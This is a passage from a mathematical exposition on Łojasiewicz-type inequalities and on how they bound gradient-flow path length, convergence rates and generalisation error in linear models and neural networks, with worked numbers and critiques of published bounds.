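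Łojasiewicz proved that every analytic function, meaning one that agrees with its Taylor series near each point, satisfies the inequality in a neighbourhood of each point. A gradient flow on such a function therefore converges if it stays bounded. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) applies this result to convolutional networks without nonlinear activations, where proving convergence reduces to showing that the parameters stay bounded.

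The theorem gives little information about the length of the path, because c, θ and the size of the neighbourhood can differ from point to point. As *Complexities of Armijo-like algorithms in Deep Learning context* (2024) notes, a local inequality applies only once the parameters are close to their limit, so it bounds the length of only the last part of the path. Bounding the whole distance requires a single pair of constants, c and θ, that holds along the entire path.

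### The distance formula

Write ℓ for the remaining loss L − L∞. By the chain rule,

d/dt ℓ^(1−θ) = −(1−θ) ℓ^(−θ) ‖∇L‖² ≤ −c(1−θ) ‖∇L‖.

The second step applies the Łojasiewicz inequality to one of the two factors ‖∇L‖. The other factor is the speed of the parameters, so integrating from 0 to T gives the estimate of Liu and colleagues:

distance ≤ path length ≤ [ℓ(0)^(1−θ) − ℓ(T)^(1−θ)] / (c(1−θ)).

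The bound depends on training time only through the remaining loss, so it stops growing if the loss stops falling. In the rent problem, the right-hand side is 2(0.5 − √L(T)) = 1 − e^(−T/2), which is the exact distance travelled at every T.

Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, L∞ is zero and c is 1. If training runs to convergence, the bound is 2√0.5 ≈ 1.41 for θ = 1/2 and 4 × 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 3.36 for θ = 3/4. For θ = 0.9 it is about 9.3, and it goes to infinity as θ approaches 1.

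With a larger θ, more of the bound on distance comes from late in training. The bound for removing the first 99 per cent of the loss is 1.27 out of a total of 1.41 for θ = 1/2, and 2.30 out of 3.36 for θ = 3/4. In the second case, the last one per cent of the loss accounts for almost a third of the bound, so stopping a little early shrinks the radius considerably.

The power law is only one possible lower limit on the slope. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, replaces it with a general function α of the remaining loss and proves that

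path length ≤ ∫ ds/α(s), with s running from 0 to ℓ(0).

For α(s) = c s^θ, this gives the formula above, and the integral is finite exactly when θ < 1. The loss e^(−w) has α(s) = s, so θ = 1 and the integral is infinite.

Sontag's version also covers losses that are steep enough for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality near the minimum but too shallow for it farther away. One such loss comes from logistic regression with one parameter and two examples, where the inputs are 1 and 2 and the labels differ. Far from the minimum, this loss grows without limit while its slope approaches 1 on one side and 2 on the other, so no single c satisfies the inequality everywhere. But the loss never rises along gradient flow, so the inequality only has to hold at or below the initial loss. It does hold there, with a c that depends on the starting point. For distant starting points, the length bound grows in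 proportion to the initial loss, whereas the usual Polyak–Łojasiewicz bound grows like its square root.

### Convergence rates

The same inequality determines how fast the loss falls. Putting it into the chain rule gives dℓ/dt ≤ −c²ℓ^(2θ). For θ = 1/2 the solution is exponential:

ℓ(t) ≤ ℓ(0) e^(−c²t).

For θ above 1/2, the quantity ℓ^(1−2θ) grows at a rate of at least c²(2θ − 1), so the loss falls at least as fast as a power of time:

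ℓ(t) ≤ ℓ(0) (1 + Mt)^(−1/(2θ−1)), with M = c²(2θ − 1) ℓ(0)^(2θ−1).

With an initial loss of 0.5 and c = 1, as before, training with θ = 1/2 is guaranteed to remove 99 per cent of the loss by T = 4.6 and 99.99 per cent by T = 9.2. For θ = 3/4, these times are 25 and 280. The difference in training time between the two cases is much larger than the difference in distance, because most of the extra time is spent moving very slowly.

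### The constants depend on the path

A tiny network shows why c and θ are hard to predict. Liu and colleagues consider a linear network with D layers and one weight per layer, where the loss is the square of the product of the weights. They show that this loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality everywhere with θ = 1 − 1/(2D) and c = 2√D. For two layers, θ = 3/4 and c ≈ 2.83.

If the two weights start at 1 and 0.5, the loss starts at 0.25 and the distance formula gives a limit of 1.00. Both squared weights shrink at the same rate, so w₁² − w₂² stays at 0.75, and this gives a tighter limit. The squared gradient norm is 4(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss, and w₁² + w₂² is at least 0.75, so the squared norm is at least three times the loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality therefore holds along this path with c = √3, which lowers the limit to 0.58. The weights end at 0.87 and 0, a distance of 0.52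 from the start. If the weights start out equal, the conserved difference is zero, this argument gives no useful bound, and 3/4 is the correct value of θ.

The same difficulty arises in larger linear networks. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, derives a convergence rate from the smallest eigenvalues of products of each weight matrix with its transpose. The survey notes that this rate is difficult to apply because the eigenvalues change during training. Some proofs avoid the problem by keeping the parameters close to a favourable starting point. For example, *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) establishes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality inside a ball around well-chosen initial parameters.

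In other cases the inequality holds only for part of training. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer and proves the inequality only for the period after an initial phase. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is useful for that initial phase, especially if the loss plateaus, because the small loss reduction then keeps the distance small. Suppose the loss takes 5 units of time to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, after which the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds with c = 1 and L∞ = 0. The parameters move at most √(5 × 0.1) = 0.71 in the first phase and 2√0.4 = 1.26 in the second, for a total of at most 1.97. Using a single pair of constants for the whole path would require a c small enough to hold on the plateau, which could give a far worse bound.

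### How long is the path compared with the straight line?

The distance formula bounds the length of the path taken by gradient flow, although the risk bound requires only the distance between the path's endpoints. Gupta and colleagues study how much longer the path can be than the straight line from its start to the nearest minimiser.

Let β be the largest curvature, μ the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant and κ = β/μ the condition number. With c = √(2μ), the distance formula limits the full path to √(2ℓ(0)/μ). A loss with curvature at most β satisfies ℓ(0) ≤ (β/2) × (distance to the nearest minimiser)². Combining the two gives

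path length ≤ √κ × distance to the nearest minimiser.

For quadratic losses, the factor √κ improves to 1 + 2.5√(log κ). When κ is a million, this reduces the factor from 1,000 to about 10. Gupta and colleagues also construct quadratic losses whose paths are at least 0.45√(log κ) times as long as the straight line, given enough dimensions, so √(log κ) is the right order of growth.

For losses that satisfy only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the largest possible factor is still unknown. Gupta and colleagues prove that the factor in their worst example is at least κ^(1/4)/(6 log κ), again given enough dimensions. This rules out a logarithmic limit for the whole class, but it is far below √κ, and they do not know whether the true value is closer to this bound or to √κ. The lower bound is also weak in practice, because its constants keep it below the trivial value of 1 until κ is above about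 170 million. In simulations of the same example, the factor was closer to 3κ^(1/4)/log κ, or about 7 for κ equal to a million.

In both lower bounds, the coordinates fall to zero one after another, so the flow follows the edges of a cube instead of its diagonal. For example, in two dimensions with curvatures 100 and 1, a flow starting at (1, 1) brings the first coordinate almost to zero before the second has moved much. Its path is about 1.95 long, compared with 1.41 for the diagonal.

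The distance formula gives 10 for this path, so most of the slack comes from the constant c, which has to fit the flattest direction. The formula applies c to the whole initial loss, although 99 per cent of that loss belongs to the steep direction and disappears within a short distance. For a network with a wide range of curvatures, the radius can therefore be a large overestimate even if the path is almost straight.

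A path can also wind a lot without being long. *A convex function satisfying the Lojasiewicz inequality but failing the gradient conjecture* (2021) constructs a convex loss in the plane on which every gradient path spirals around the minimum infinitely many times. The turns shrink so quickly that their total length is finite, as the distance formula implies.

### Gradient descent with a finite step

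If the curvature is at most β, one step of gradient descent with step size η lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖². The energy identity becomes an inequality:

sum of η‖∇L‖² over the steps ≤ loss reduction / (1 − ηβ/2).

The rest of the argument is the same as before. The remaining loss falls at each step, so an integral over ℓ can replace the sum over steps. The argument gives the divisor 1 − ηβ/2 in the distance estimate of Liu and colleagues. For η up to 1/β, the divisor is at least 1/2, so finite steps at most double the distance bound. Chewi shows that, under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and for the same step sizes, the remaining loss after N steps is at most (1 − μη)^N times its initial value. *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (2023) proves a related bound on path length for a wide class of losses. In this bound,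 finite steps add a term proportional to the largest step size.

In the rent problem, β is 1/2. A step size of 0.1 raises the length limit from 1 to 1.03, and a step size of 3 raises it to 4. With a step size of 3, each step overshoots and halves the error, so the steps have lengths 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on. These lengths add up to 3, but the endpoint is only 1 away from the start. Oscillation therefore lengthens the path much more than it increases the distance from the start, so a radius based on path length becomes less informative as the step size grows.

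### Measured exponents for trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested the inequality on real training runs. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

log ‖∇L‖ ≥ log c + θ log(L − L∞).

They recorded the loss and the gradient norm at many points during training, ran a linear regression on the logarithms, and took the slope as θ. They then set c to the smallest value of ‖∇L‖/(L − L∞)^θ among those points. By repeating the fit as they recorded more points, they could check whether θ and c settled.

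Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer perceptron with 100 hidden units on the MNIST digits, and two deep image networks, ResNet18 and Wide-ResNet-16-8, on CIFAR-10. For all three they used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 and a step size of 0.01. They trained the perceptron for 1,000 epochs and took L∞ to be zero. They stopped the other two when the loss fell below 0.001 and used the lowest recorded loss as L∞. For comparison, they ran full gradient descent on a synthetic linear regression with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, where theory predicts θ = 1/2. The table gives the mean and standard error over ten runs.

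| Model | θ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.496 ± 0.001 | 0.063 ± 0.0015 |
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.785 ± 0.005 | 0.066 ± 0.013 |
| ResNet18 | 0.751 ± 0.019 | 0.068 ± 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.514 ± 0.011 | 0.169 ± 0.037 |

These differences change the radius. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is about 2.3 for a uniform guess among ten classes. If the loss falls from 2.3 to zero, the mean values of c and θ limit the distance to 84 for the perceptron, 73 for ResNet18 and 18 for the Wide ResNet. Liu and colleagues connect the Wide ResNet's low exponent with proofs that very wide networks satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

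They also tried the method on a loss for which the inequality is false. The function e^(−1/|w|), set to 0 at w = 0, has derivatives of every order but is not analytic. Its slope is L(ln L)², which falls below cL^θ as L goes to zero, for every c > 0 and every θ < 1. The fitted values of θ and c did not settle even after a million steps, which correctly indicated that the inequality fails. The path is still short, since the parameter moves from 0.1 towards 0, and integrating ds/α(s) with α(s) = s(ln s)² gives exactly 0.1. The Łojasiewicz inequality is therefore sufficient for a short path but not necessary.

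### What a fit along one path leaves open

The inequality holds at every recorded point by construction, because c is the smallest ratio in the record. It would also hold there for any other θ, with a different c, as long as no recorded gradient is exactly zero. The evidence is therefore whether the estimates settle, which depends on what happens after the record ends.

For classification this is a serious gap. Cross-entropy is positive for every finite setting of the parameters, so training can drive it to zero only if the parameters go to infinity. In that case no θ below 1 can hold along the whole path with L∞ = 0. For example, take the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) of a single parameter and plot its gradient against the loss on log-log axes. The slope of the curve is 0.69 at w = 0 and 0.95 when the loss is 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the loss vanishes. A straight line between the first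 two points has a slope of 0.86, which could pass for a valid exponent even though the path is infinitely long. The fitted values for the ResNets are therefore best read as describing training down to a loss of about 0.001. They can still go into a risk bound for a model stopped at that point, but they don't show that the whole path has a finite length.

The choice of L∞ adds to the uncertainty. The lowest recorded loss is only an upper estimate of L∞, and near the end of training the error in this estimate is as large as the remaining loss. On a logarithmic scale, points from this stage can noticeably shift the slope. *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate the exponent from behaviour near the limit, where this error matters most, and that the result is not a global exponent.

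A fit also does not cover the points beside the path. Training follows a different path if it begins from another starting point or uses other random batches. The small spread over ten runs suggests that the constants are similar for typical starts. However, the spread of c is still around 20 per cent for all three networks, and the radius is inversely proportional to c, so the radius varies too.

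Each fit also uses only one training set. A radius for a risk bound has to cover the path for nearly every training set, so Liu and colleagues assume that, with high probability over the draw, c stays above some fixed value and θ below another. They cite the small spread in their table as support, but those ten runs used the same training examples and varied the initial parameters and the order of the data. In a separate experiment, changing the size of the training subset or flipping labels changed the constants, which matters for how the bounds behave as n grows.

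## From distance travelled to a bound on population risk

Liu and colleagues use the distance formula to set the radius of a fixed ball around the starting point, and then apply the standard bound to that ball. Their theorem covers models of the form

f(w, x) = Ψ(α₁·x, …, αₚ·x, β₁, …, β_q).

Each αᵢ is a vector with one weight per input coordinate, each βⱼ is a single number, and Ψ is a fixed function. A linear model with an offset has p = 1, q = 1 and Ψ(s, t) = s + t. Fully connected and convolutional networks also have this form. Inputs have length at most 1.

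Training stops when the training loss first reaches a fraction ε of its initial value L(0). If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its slope in the prediction is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

population risk ≤ εL(0) + 2√2 rG/√n + 3√((3(p+q) + ln(4/δ))/(2n)).

Here r is the radius of the ball. G measures how strongly Ψ responds to its p+q arguments, and is the square root of the sum of the squares of Ψ's steepest slopes in each argument. The first term is the optimisation term, the second the complexity term and the third the confidence term.

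### Where the terms come from

The stopping rule sets the training loss to εL(0), which gives the optimisation term directly. The other two terms bound the generalisation gap.

The radius must not depend on the sample, so c and θ here stand for the limits that Liu and colleagues assume for nearly all samples. Let A be an upper limit on the initial loss that fails with probability at most δ/2. If training can reach zero loss, the distance formula gives

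r = A^(1−θ) (1 − ε^(1−θ)) / (c(1−θ)).

They also give a formula for training that levels off at a positive loss, but one step in its proof can fail. That step replaces the initial loss with A in two places, and the second replacement makes the radius smaller. Suppose θ = 1/2, c = 1, the initial loss is 1, A is 1.1 and the loss converges to 0.5. The distance formula then allows a path of length 1.41, but their radius is only 1.10. Leaving out the negative part of their formula repairs the step but makes the ball somewhat larger.

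The ball limits the total movement, but the complexity estimate needs a separate limit for each block, meaning each vector αᵢ and each number βⱼ. Liu and colleagues therefore cover the ball with boxes. They round the squared movement of each of the D = p+q blocks up to a positive multiple of r²/D. Rounding adds at most r²/D per block, so the squared limits add up to at most 2r². There are N = C(2D−1, D−1) ways to divide 2D units of r²/D among D blocks with at least one unit each, so N boxes are enough.

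Within one box, block i moves by at most aᵢ. By the proof for linear models, the complexity of the inner product αᵢ·x is at most aᵢ/√n, and the same limit holds for a single number. Each block's limit is then multiplied by the slope of Ψ in the corresponding argument. Since the aᵢ² sum to at most 2r², summing over the blocks and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total complexity by √2 rG/√n. The standard bound contains twice the complexity, which gives the factor 2√2.

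The bound must hold in all N boxes at once, because nobody knows in advance which one training will end in. If the bound may fail in each box with probability δ/(2N), the confidence term contains ln(4N/δ). Liu and colleagues show that ln N is less than 3(p+q), which is where the 3(p+q) in the bound comes from. This estimate is loose, since N is less than 4^(p+q) and so ln N is below 1.39(p+q).

### A linear example

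For the linear model with an offset, p+q = 2 and G = √2, so the complexity term is 4r/√n. As an example, we assume that r = 2, δ = 0.05 and the remaining training loss is 0.01.

| Term | n = 10,000 | n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Complexity | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Confidence | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Total | 0.158 | 0.084 |

Four times as much data halves the complexity and confidence terms but leaves the optimisation term unchanged. With a million examples, the total is 0.025, and the largest part of it is the remaining training loss, which only longer training reduces.

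The bound is larger than it needs to be for a linear model, because the argument also covers other models. For a linear model, the BX/√n bound applies to the whole ball at once, so no boxes are needed. If the offset is counted as an extra input coordinate equal to 1, the inputs have length at most √2. For n = 10,000, the complexity term is then 0.057 and the confidence term 0.044, and the bound falls from 0.158 to 0.111.

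### Training time needed for the 1/√n rate

For the whole bound to fall like 1/√n, the remaining training loss has to fall at that rate too. When the loss converges to zero, the convergence rates from the Łojasiewicz inequality give a training time that is always sufficient. For θ = 1/2, setting L(0)e^(−c²T) equal to 1/√n gives

T = (ln n)/(2c²) + (ln L(0))/c².

For θ above 1/2, the same calculation gives

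T = (n^(θ−1/2) − L(0)^(1−2θ)) / (c²(2θ−1)).

The table shows these times for c = 1 and an initial loss of 1.

| θ | T for n = 10,000 | T for n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 18 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 85 |

For θ = 1/2, quadrupling the data adds only 0.7 to the training time. For larger θ, it multiplies the time by slightly more than 4^(θ−1/2). Both results assume that c stays the same as n grows. If c falls, the required time rises like 1/c².

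The constants that Liu and colleagues fitted for their MNIST perceptron, θ = 0.785 and c = 0.066, make these times much longer. With an initial loss of 2.3 and the usual 60,000 training images, the formula gives T ≈ 9,000, or about 900,000 steps of size 0.01. They trained the perceptron for close to that long, roughly 940,000 steps over 1,000 epochs.

### The trade-off as ε falls

In the linear example, suppose θ = 1/2, c = 1 and the initial loss is 1. The radius is then 2(1 − √ε), and for n = 10,000 the bound changes as follows.

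| ε | Radius | Optimisation term | Complexity term | Total with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.068 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.358 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.150 |
| 0.0016 | 1.92 | 0.0016 | 0.077 | 0.147 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.148 |

The bound is lowest at ε = 0.0016, but training to convergence raises it by only 0.0016, so the theorem gives little reason to stop early in this case. Stopping early lowers the bound more when θ is larger, because more of the distance limit then comes from the end of training. With θ = 3/4 and the other values unchanged, the first two terms add up to 0.160 at convergence and 0.119 at the best stopping point, ε ≈ 0.014.

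In general, stopping at the best point saves an amount of order n^(−1/(2θ)). This falls faster than 1/√n for every θ below 1, so early stopping matters less as n grows and changes neither the rate of the bound nor the constant in front of 1/√n. Noisy labels would justify stopping early only through some other effect, such as c falling as training has to fit more noise.

### Squared loss and the square root

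The squared loss has no upper limit, and its slope grows with the error, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Liu and colleagues train with half the squared error but evaluate the model with a different loss, which lies between 0 and some limit l₀, has slope at most √l₀ and is zero for a perfect prediction. One such loss equals half the squared error up to an error of √l₀ and stays constant beyond that.

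The optimisation term is now the average evaluation loss on the training examples, which still has to be expressed through the training loss. Because of the limit on its slope, the evaluation loss is at most √l₀ times the absolute error on each example. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error, which is √(2εL(0)). The optimisation term therefore becomes

√(2l₀ εL(0)).

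With l₀ = 1 and a remaining training loss of 0.01, this is 0.14 instead of 0.01. For it to fall to 1/√n, the training loss has to fall to 1/(2n). With n = 10,000, c = 1 and an initial loss of 1, lowering the training loss to 1/(2n) instead of 0.01 raises the sufficient training time from 4.6 to 9.9 for θ = 1/2 and from 18 to 281 for θ = 3/4. The time grows like (ln n)/c² for θ = 1/2 and like n^(2θ−1) for θ above 1/2.

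The square root is necessary for some evaluation losses. If every prediction is off by 0.14, half the squared error is about 0.01 but the absolute error is 0.14. The square root is unnecessary for the capped squared loss, because capping never increases a loss, so the average capped loss on the training examples is at most εL(0). With this kind of loss, which the rent problem uses, a training loss of order 1/√n is enough, and the shorter training times apply.

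### Two-layer networks and the number of blocks

The number of blocks matters little for linear models but limits the theorem severely for networks. A network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output has m weight vectors between the input and the hidden layer, and m single weights between the hidden layer and the output. So p = q = m, and 3(p+q) is 6m. For these networks, with l₀ = 1, Liu and colleagues obtain

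population risk ≤ √(2εL(0)) + 4r²/√n + 3√((6m + ln(12/δ))/(2n)),

where the population risk is measured with the evaluation loss.

Counting blocks works much better than counting parameters when the inputs have many coordinates. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates, so a network with 20 hidden units has about 61,000 parameters. With n = 10,000, the network is overparameterised and √(parameters/n) is 2.5, but the confidence term is only 0.24 at δ = 0.05.

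The confidence term grows like √(m/n) and reaches 1 when the width m is about n/27, so from that width on the bound is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1. When m equals n, the term is 5.2. With the sharper estimate of ln N, the term reaches 1 when m is about n/12, so the bound is still vacuous for networks whose width is comparable to the sample size.

The advantage over parameter counting also disappears with depth. Only weights attached to the input form long vectors, and every weight in a later layer is its own block. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,200 blocks, so for n = 10,000 the confidence term is about 3.7.

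Liu and colleagues tested their two-layer bound on two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars. They trained a network with 512 hidden units on between 1,000 and 10,000 images, using full-batch gradient descent and cross-entropy loss. They then plotted

1/(c²(1−θ)²√n) + √(m/n)

with the measured c and θ. The curve fell as n grew, and they took this as evidence that the bound is non-vacuous. But the curve leaves out the constants. With the constants from the theorem, the confidence term alone is 3.7 at n = 1,000 and 1.2 at n = 10,000, so the full bound was above 1 at every sample size they tried. The experiment supports only the claim that the expression shrinks with n.

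### The size of the starting weights

The complexity term contains the factor r² because the slopes of Ψ depend on the weights. The output's sensitivity to an output weight is proportional to the activation of the corresponding hidden unit, and its sensitivity to a hidden unit is proportional to that unit's output weight. Liu and colleagues bound G by √2 r, so 2√2 rG becomes 4r².

This bound on G assumes that every weight lies within its box's limits around zero. Training takes place in a ball around the starting point, and a ReLU network whose weights all start at zero has zero gradient and never moves. The slopes must therefore include the starting weights. A second difficulty is that the lemma for changing one argument of Ψ at a time applies to a fixed function, whereas the other blocks vary as well. For two-layer networks, a direct calculation avoids both problems and gives a complexity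 of order

r(r + ‖w(0)‖)/√n.

With a commonly used random initialisation, in which each hidden unit starts with a weight vector of length about 1, ‖w(0)‖ is about √m. The width m then appears in the complexity term as well as the confidence term.

Even the smaller expression 4r²/√n is far too large with measured constants. For the MNIST perceptron, the fitted c and θ give a radius of 84, so with 60,000 images 4r²/√n is about 115. This calculation ignores that the network has ten outputs instead of one, but that can hardly account for a factor of 100. The confidence term is only 0.21 because the network has 100 hidden units, so the width adds much less to the bound here than the radius does.

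Newer complexity estimates avoid the term 6m. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure movement by a path-norm. For a network with one output, this is the sum, over hidden units, of the size of the unit's output weight times the distance its weight vector has moved from initialisation. Their complexity bound contains this path-norm times a factor that grows only like the square root of ln m. They prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant, and the theorem covers any activation function with bounded slope.

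The distance formula can be used in this result. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path-norm is at most the length of the output weight vector times the distance moved by the hidden weights, so it is at most (‖v(0)‖ + r)r, where v(0) holds the initial output weights. Replacing the boxes with Lei and Xie's estimate therefore removes the direct dependence on the number of blocks. But their bound also contains a term for the hidden layer's activations at initialisation, and this term can still grow with the width unless the initial weights are small enough.

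Lei and Xie report values below 1 for highly overparameterised networks. They also find that the path-norm from initialisation can be much smaller than the ordinary path-norm, which measures the weight vectors from zero. Their calculation uses the weights of trained networks, so it doesn't depend on a limit from the Łojasiewicz inequality. For very wide networks, Liu and colleagues also switch to a complexity estimate based on the tangent kernel.

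### Comparing gradients instead of losses

A different conversion applies the Łojasiewicz inequality to the population risk and doesn't use path length at all. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, assume that every w in a fixed class satisfies

excess risk ≤ μ‖gradient of the population risk‖^α,

with α between 1 and 2. They call this gradient domination. It is the Łojasiewicz inequality with θ = 1/α, so α = 2 is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz case. The case α = 1 corresponds to θ = 1, which the distance formula excludes because the limit on the path length becomes infinite. Here it causes no difficulty.

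The population gradient is the training gradient plus the difference between the two. If that difference is small for every model in the class, a model with a small training gradient also has a small population gradient, and gradient domination makes its excess risk small. Up to constants, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ μ (‖∇L(w)‖^α + (worst gradient difference)^α + (ln(1/δ)/n)^(α/2)).

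The expression again has optimisation, complexity and confidence terms, but the optimisation term is now the remaining training gradient. The bound can therefore be small even when noisy labels keep the training loss high, as long as the training gradient is small. The result holds for any algorithm that finds a point with a small training gradient inside the class. If the training gradient and the worst difference are both of order 1/√n, the excess risk is of order μ/n^(α/2), which is μ/√n for α = 1 and μ/n for α = 2.

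Foster and colleagues apply this to generalised linear models, which predict the probability of a label as σ(w·x) for an increasing function σ such as the logistic curve. With squared loss, the risk is generally not convex in w. They assume that the true probability is σ(w*·x) for some w*, and that the slope of σ lies between a positive minimum s and a maximum S on the relevant range.

A short calculation shows why gradient domination then holds with α = 1. The excess risk is the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))². The inner product of the population gradient with w − w* is the average of

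2(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) σ′(w·x) (w·x − w*·x).

The first and last factors have the same sign because σ is increasing, and the last is at least 1/S times the size of the difference in σ. The inner product is therefore at least 2s/S times the excess risk. It is also at most the gradient norm times ‖w − w*‖, which is no more than 2B in a ball of radius B around zero. Dividing gives

excess risk ≤ (BS/s) × gradient norm.

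The constant in the 1/√n bound doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates d. For α = 2, the constant contains the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the input covariance, which is at least d for inputs of length at most 1. That bound is therefore of order d/n at best, and the 1/√n bound is smaller once d exceeds √n, ignoring the remaining constants. With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and d/n is 0.1.

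Foster and colleagues prove the same pair of rates for robust regression, where the loss can level off for large errors so that outliers have little influence. They also show that the rates are optimal up to constants, but those constants can be large. For the logistic curve, the minimum slope s is about e^(−BX) for inputs of length up to X, which is 0.007 for BX = 5.

Gradient descent may also leave the ball for which the theorem holds. Foster and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared length of w to the training loss, and prove a 1/√n rate for any stationary point of the penalised loss. Liu and colleagues need no penalty because their distance formula shows that the parameters stay inside the ball.

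### ReLU units and the width of the gradients

The comparison of gradients works well for smooth models but fails for a single ReLU unit, because its gradient jumps when the unit switches on or off. Suppose d is at least n and every input combines a common direction with a direction of its own. Then for any pattern of random signs, some w switches the unit on for exactly the examples with a plus sign. The gradients of these examples share the common direction, so they add up instead of cancelling. Foster and colleagues show that, in general, the complexity of the ReLU unit's gradients can be of order √(d/n), up to a constant limit, whereas for a smooth unit it is of order 1/√n for any d.

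They recover a rate that does not depend on d by restricting the class to weight vectors for which few inputs lie close to the switching point. If the fraction of inputs within a normalised distance γ of that point is at most √γ, the worst gradient difference is of order n^(−1/12). Halving that difference takes about 4,000 times as much data.

In *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2024) try to make the approach useful for deep networks. They stack the loss gradients of all n training examples into one long vector and divide it by √n. For each draw of a Gaussian noise vector, they take the largest inner product between the noise and this gradient vector over all parameter settings in the class. The average of this maximum over the noise is the loss gradient Gaussian width. They prove that the width controls the complexity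 of the gradients, so a small width gives a small gap between training and population gradients.

Researchers hope the width is small because, in experiments, the gradients of large networks have few large entries or lie close to a low-dimensional space. Those experiments look only at gradients seen in training, while the width is defined by the best alignment over the whole class. The theorem for a single ReLU unit shows that a class can contain far more varied gradients than one training run produces. For feed-forward and residual networks, Banerjee and colleagues bound the width for a single example by the Gaussian width of the last hidden layer's outputs. They also show that reusing the same sample at every step adds only a logarithmic dependence on the number of steps.

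### What can be checked

Liu and colleagues prefer their own condition because it concerns the training loss, which anyone can record during a run. The population risk and its gradient depend on the unknown distribution, and estimating them takes many fresh examples. Using the training loss therefore makes c and θ easier to compute for one run. But Liu and colleagues also assume limits on c and θ that hold for nearly every training set, and this is an assumption about the distribution. They prove only that suitable constants exist for each sample separately, which does not establish a positive lower limit on c across samples.

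The population condition is easier to defend when it can be derived from theory, as it can for generalised linear models. For deep networks the evidence is empirical. Banerjee and colleagues plotted the ratio of the population risk to the gradient norm (α = 1) and to its square (α = 2) for three kinds of network along their training paths. With α = 1 the ratio stayed below 5 for all of them, but with α = 2 it ranged from below 1 for some to above 100 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues for the training loss, where the exponent for ResNet18 was 0.75 rather than 1/2. The evidence supports the slower rate at best, and it covers only the training path, while the theorem requires the inequality throughout the class.

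In the city with a million districts, the training loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with c = √(2/n), which is why the radius grows like √n. The population risk satisfies gradient domination with α = 2 and μ = 500,000, regardless of the sample. One could see the small c directly in a recorded training run, but finding μ from data would require examples from nearly all the districts.

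For a model that has already been trained, we can avoid the assumption about c and θ by measuring the distance from start to end. We apply the complexity bound to balls of radius 1, 2, 4 and so on, allowing the bound for the kth ball to fail with probability δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so we can use the smallest ball that contains the trained model. For a measured distance of 50, the radius is 64, and ln 56 ≈ 4 is added to ln(1/δ) in the confidence term. The bound is then valid even if the Łojasiewicz inequality fails, and we use the inequality only to predict the distance before training and to relate it to the loss.

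## Linear regression, kernel regression and very wide networks

For linear regression, kernel regression and very wide networks, we can compute the radius in the bound from the training data, without fitting it to a training run. These models are also simple enough that we can check whether a bound that falls like 1/√n reflects any learning.

### Linear regression with more dimensions than examples

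Let the rows of the matrix X be the n inputs, each with d coordinates, and let y be the vector of labels. The training loss is ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n), and its gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y)/n. Writing u = Xw − y for the errors, we get

‖∇L‖² = uᵀXXᵀu/n² ≥ λmin‖u‖²/n² = (2λmin/n) L.

λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix XXᵀ, which holds the inner products of all pairs of inputs. The loss therefore satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality everywhere, with θ = 1/2 and c² = 2λmin/n. If d exceeds n and no input is a linear combination of the others, λmin is positive and gradient flow reaches zero training loss.

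From w = 0 the initial loss is ‖y‖²/(2n), so the distance formula gives

distance ≤ 2√L(0)/c = ‖y‖/√λmin.

If the labels follow a linear rule, y = Xw*, then ‖y‖ is at most √λmax‖w*‖, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue, so the distance is at most √(λmax/λmin) times ‖w*‖. For inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance, random matrix theory shows that √(λmax/λmin) is close to (1 + √(n/d))/(1 − √(n/d)) when n and d are large. This approximation equals 3 for n = d/4 and 19 for n = 0.81d, and it goes to infinity as n approaches d.

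Liu and colleagues turn this estimate into a theorem. They let n and d grow together, with n/d between two fixed limits below 1. The inputs have length at most 1, and a well-behaved linear change of coordinates makes their coordinates independent. The labels need not be linear in the inputs, but they must satisfy ‖y‖ ≤ a√λmax for a fixed a. For training to convergence and an evaluation loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

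population risk ≤ C/√n + 3√((3 + ln(4/δ))/(2n)),

where C depends on the limits for n/d and on the distribution, but not on n itself. The probability that it fails is δ plus two terms that shrink exponentially in d − n and d.

### Comparison with a model that always predicts zero

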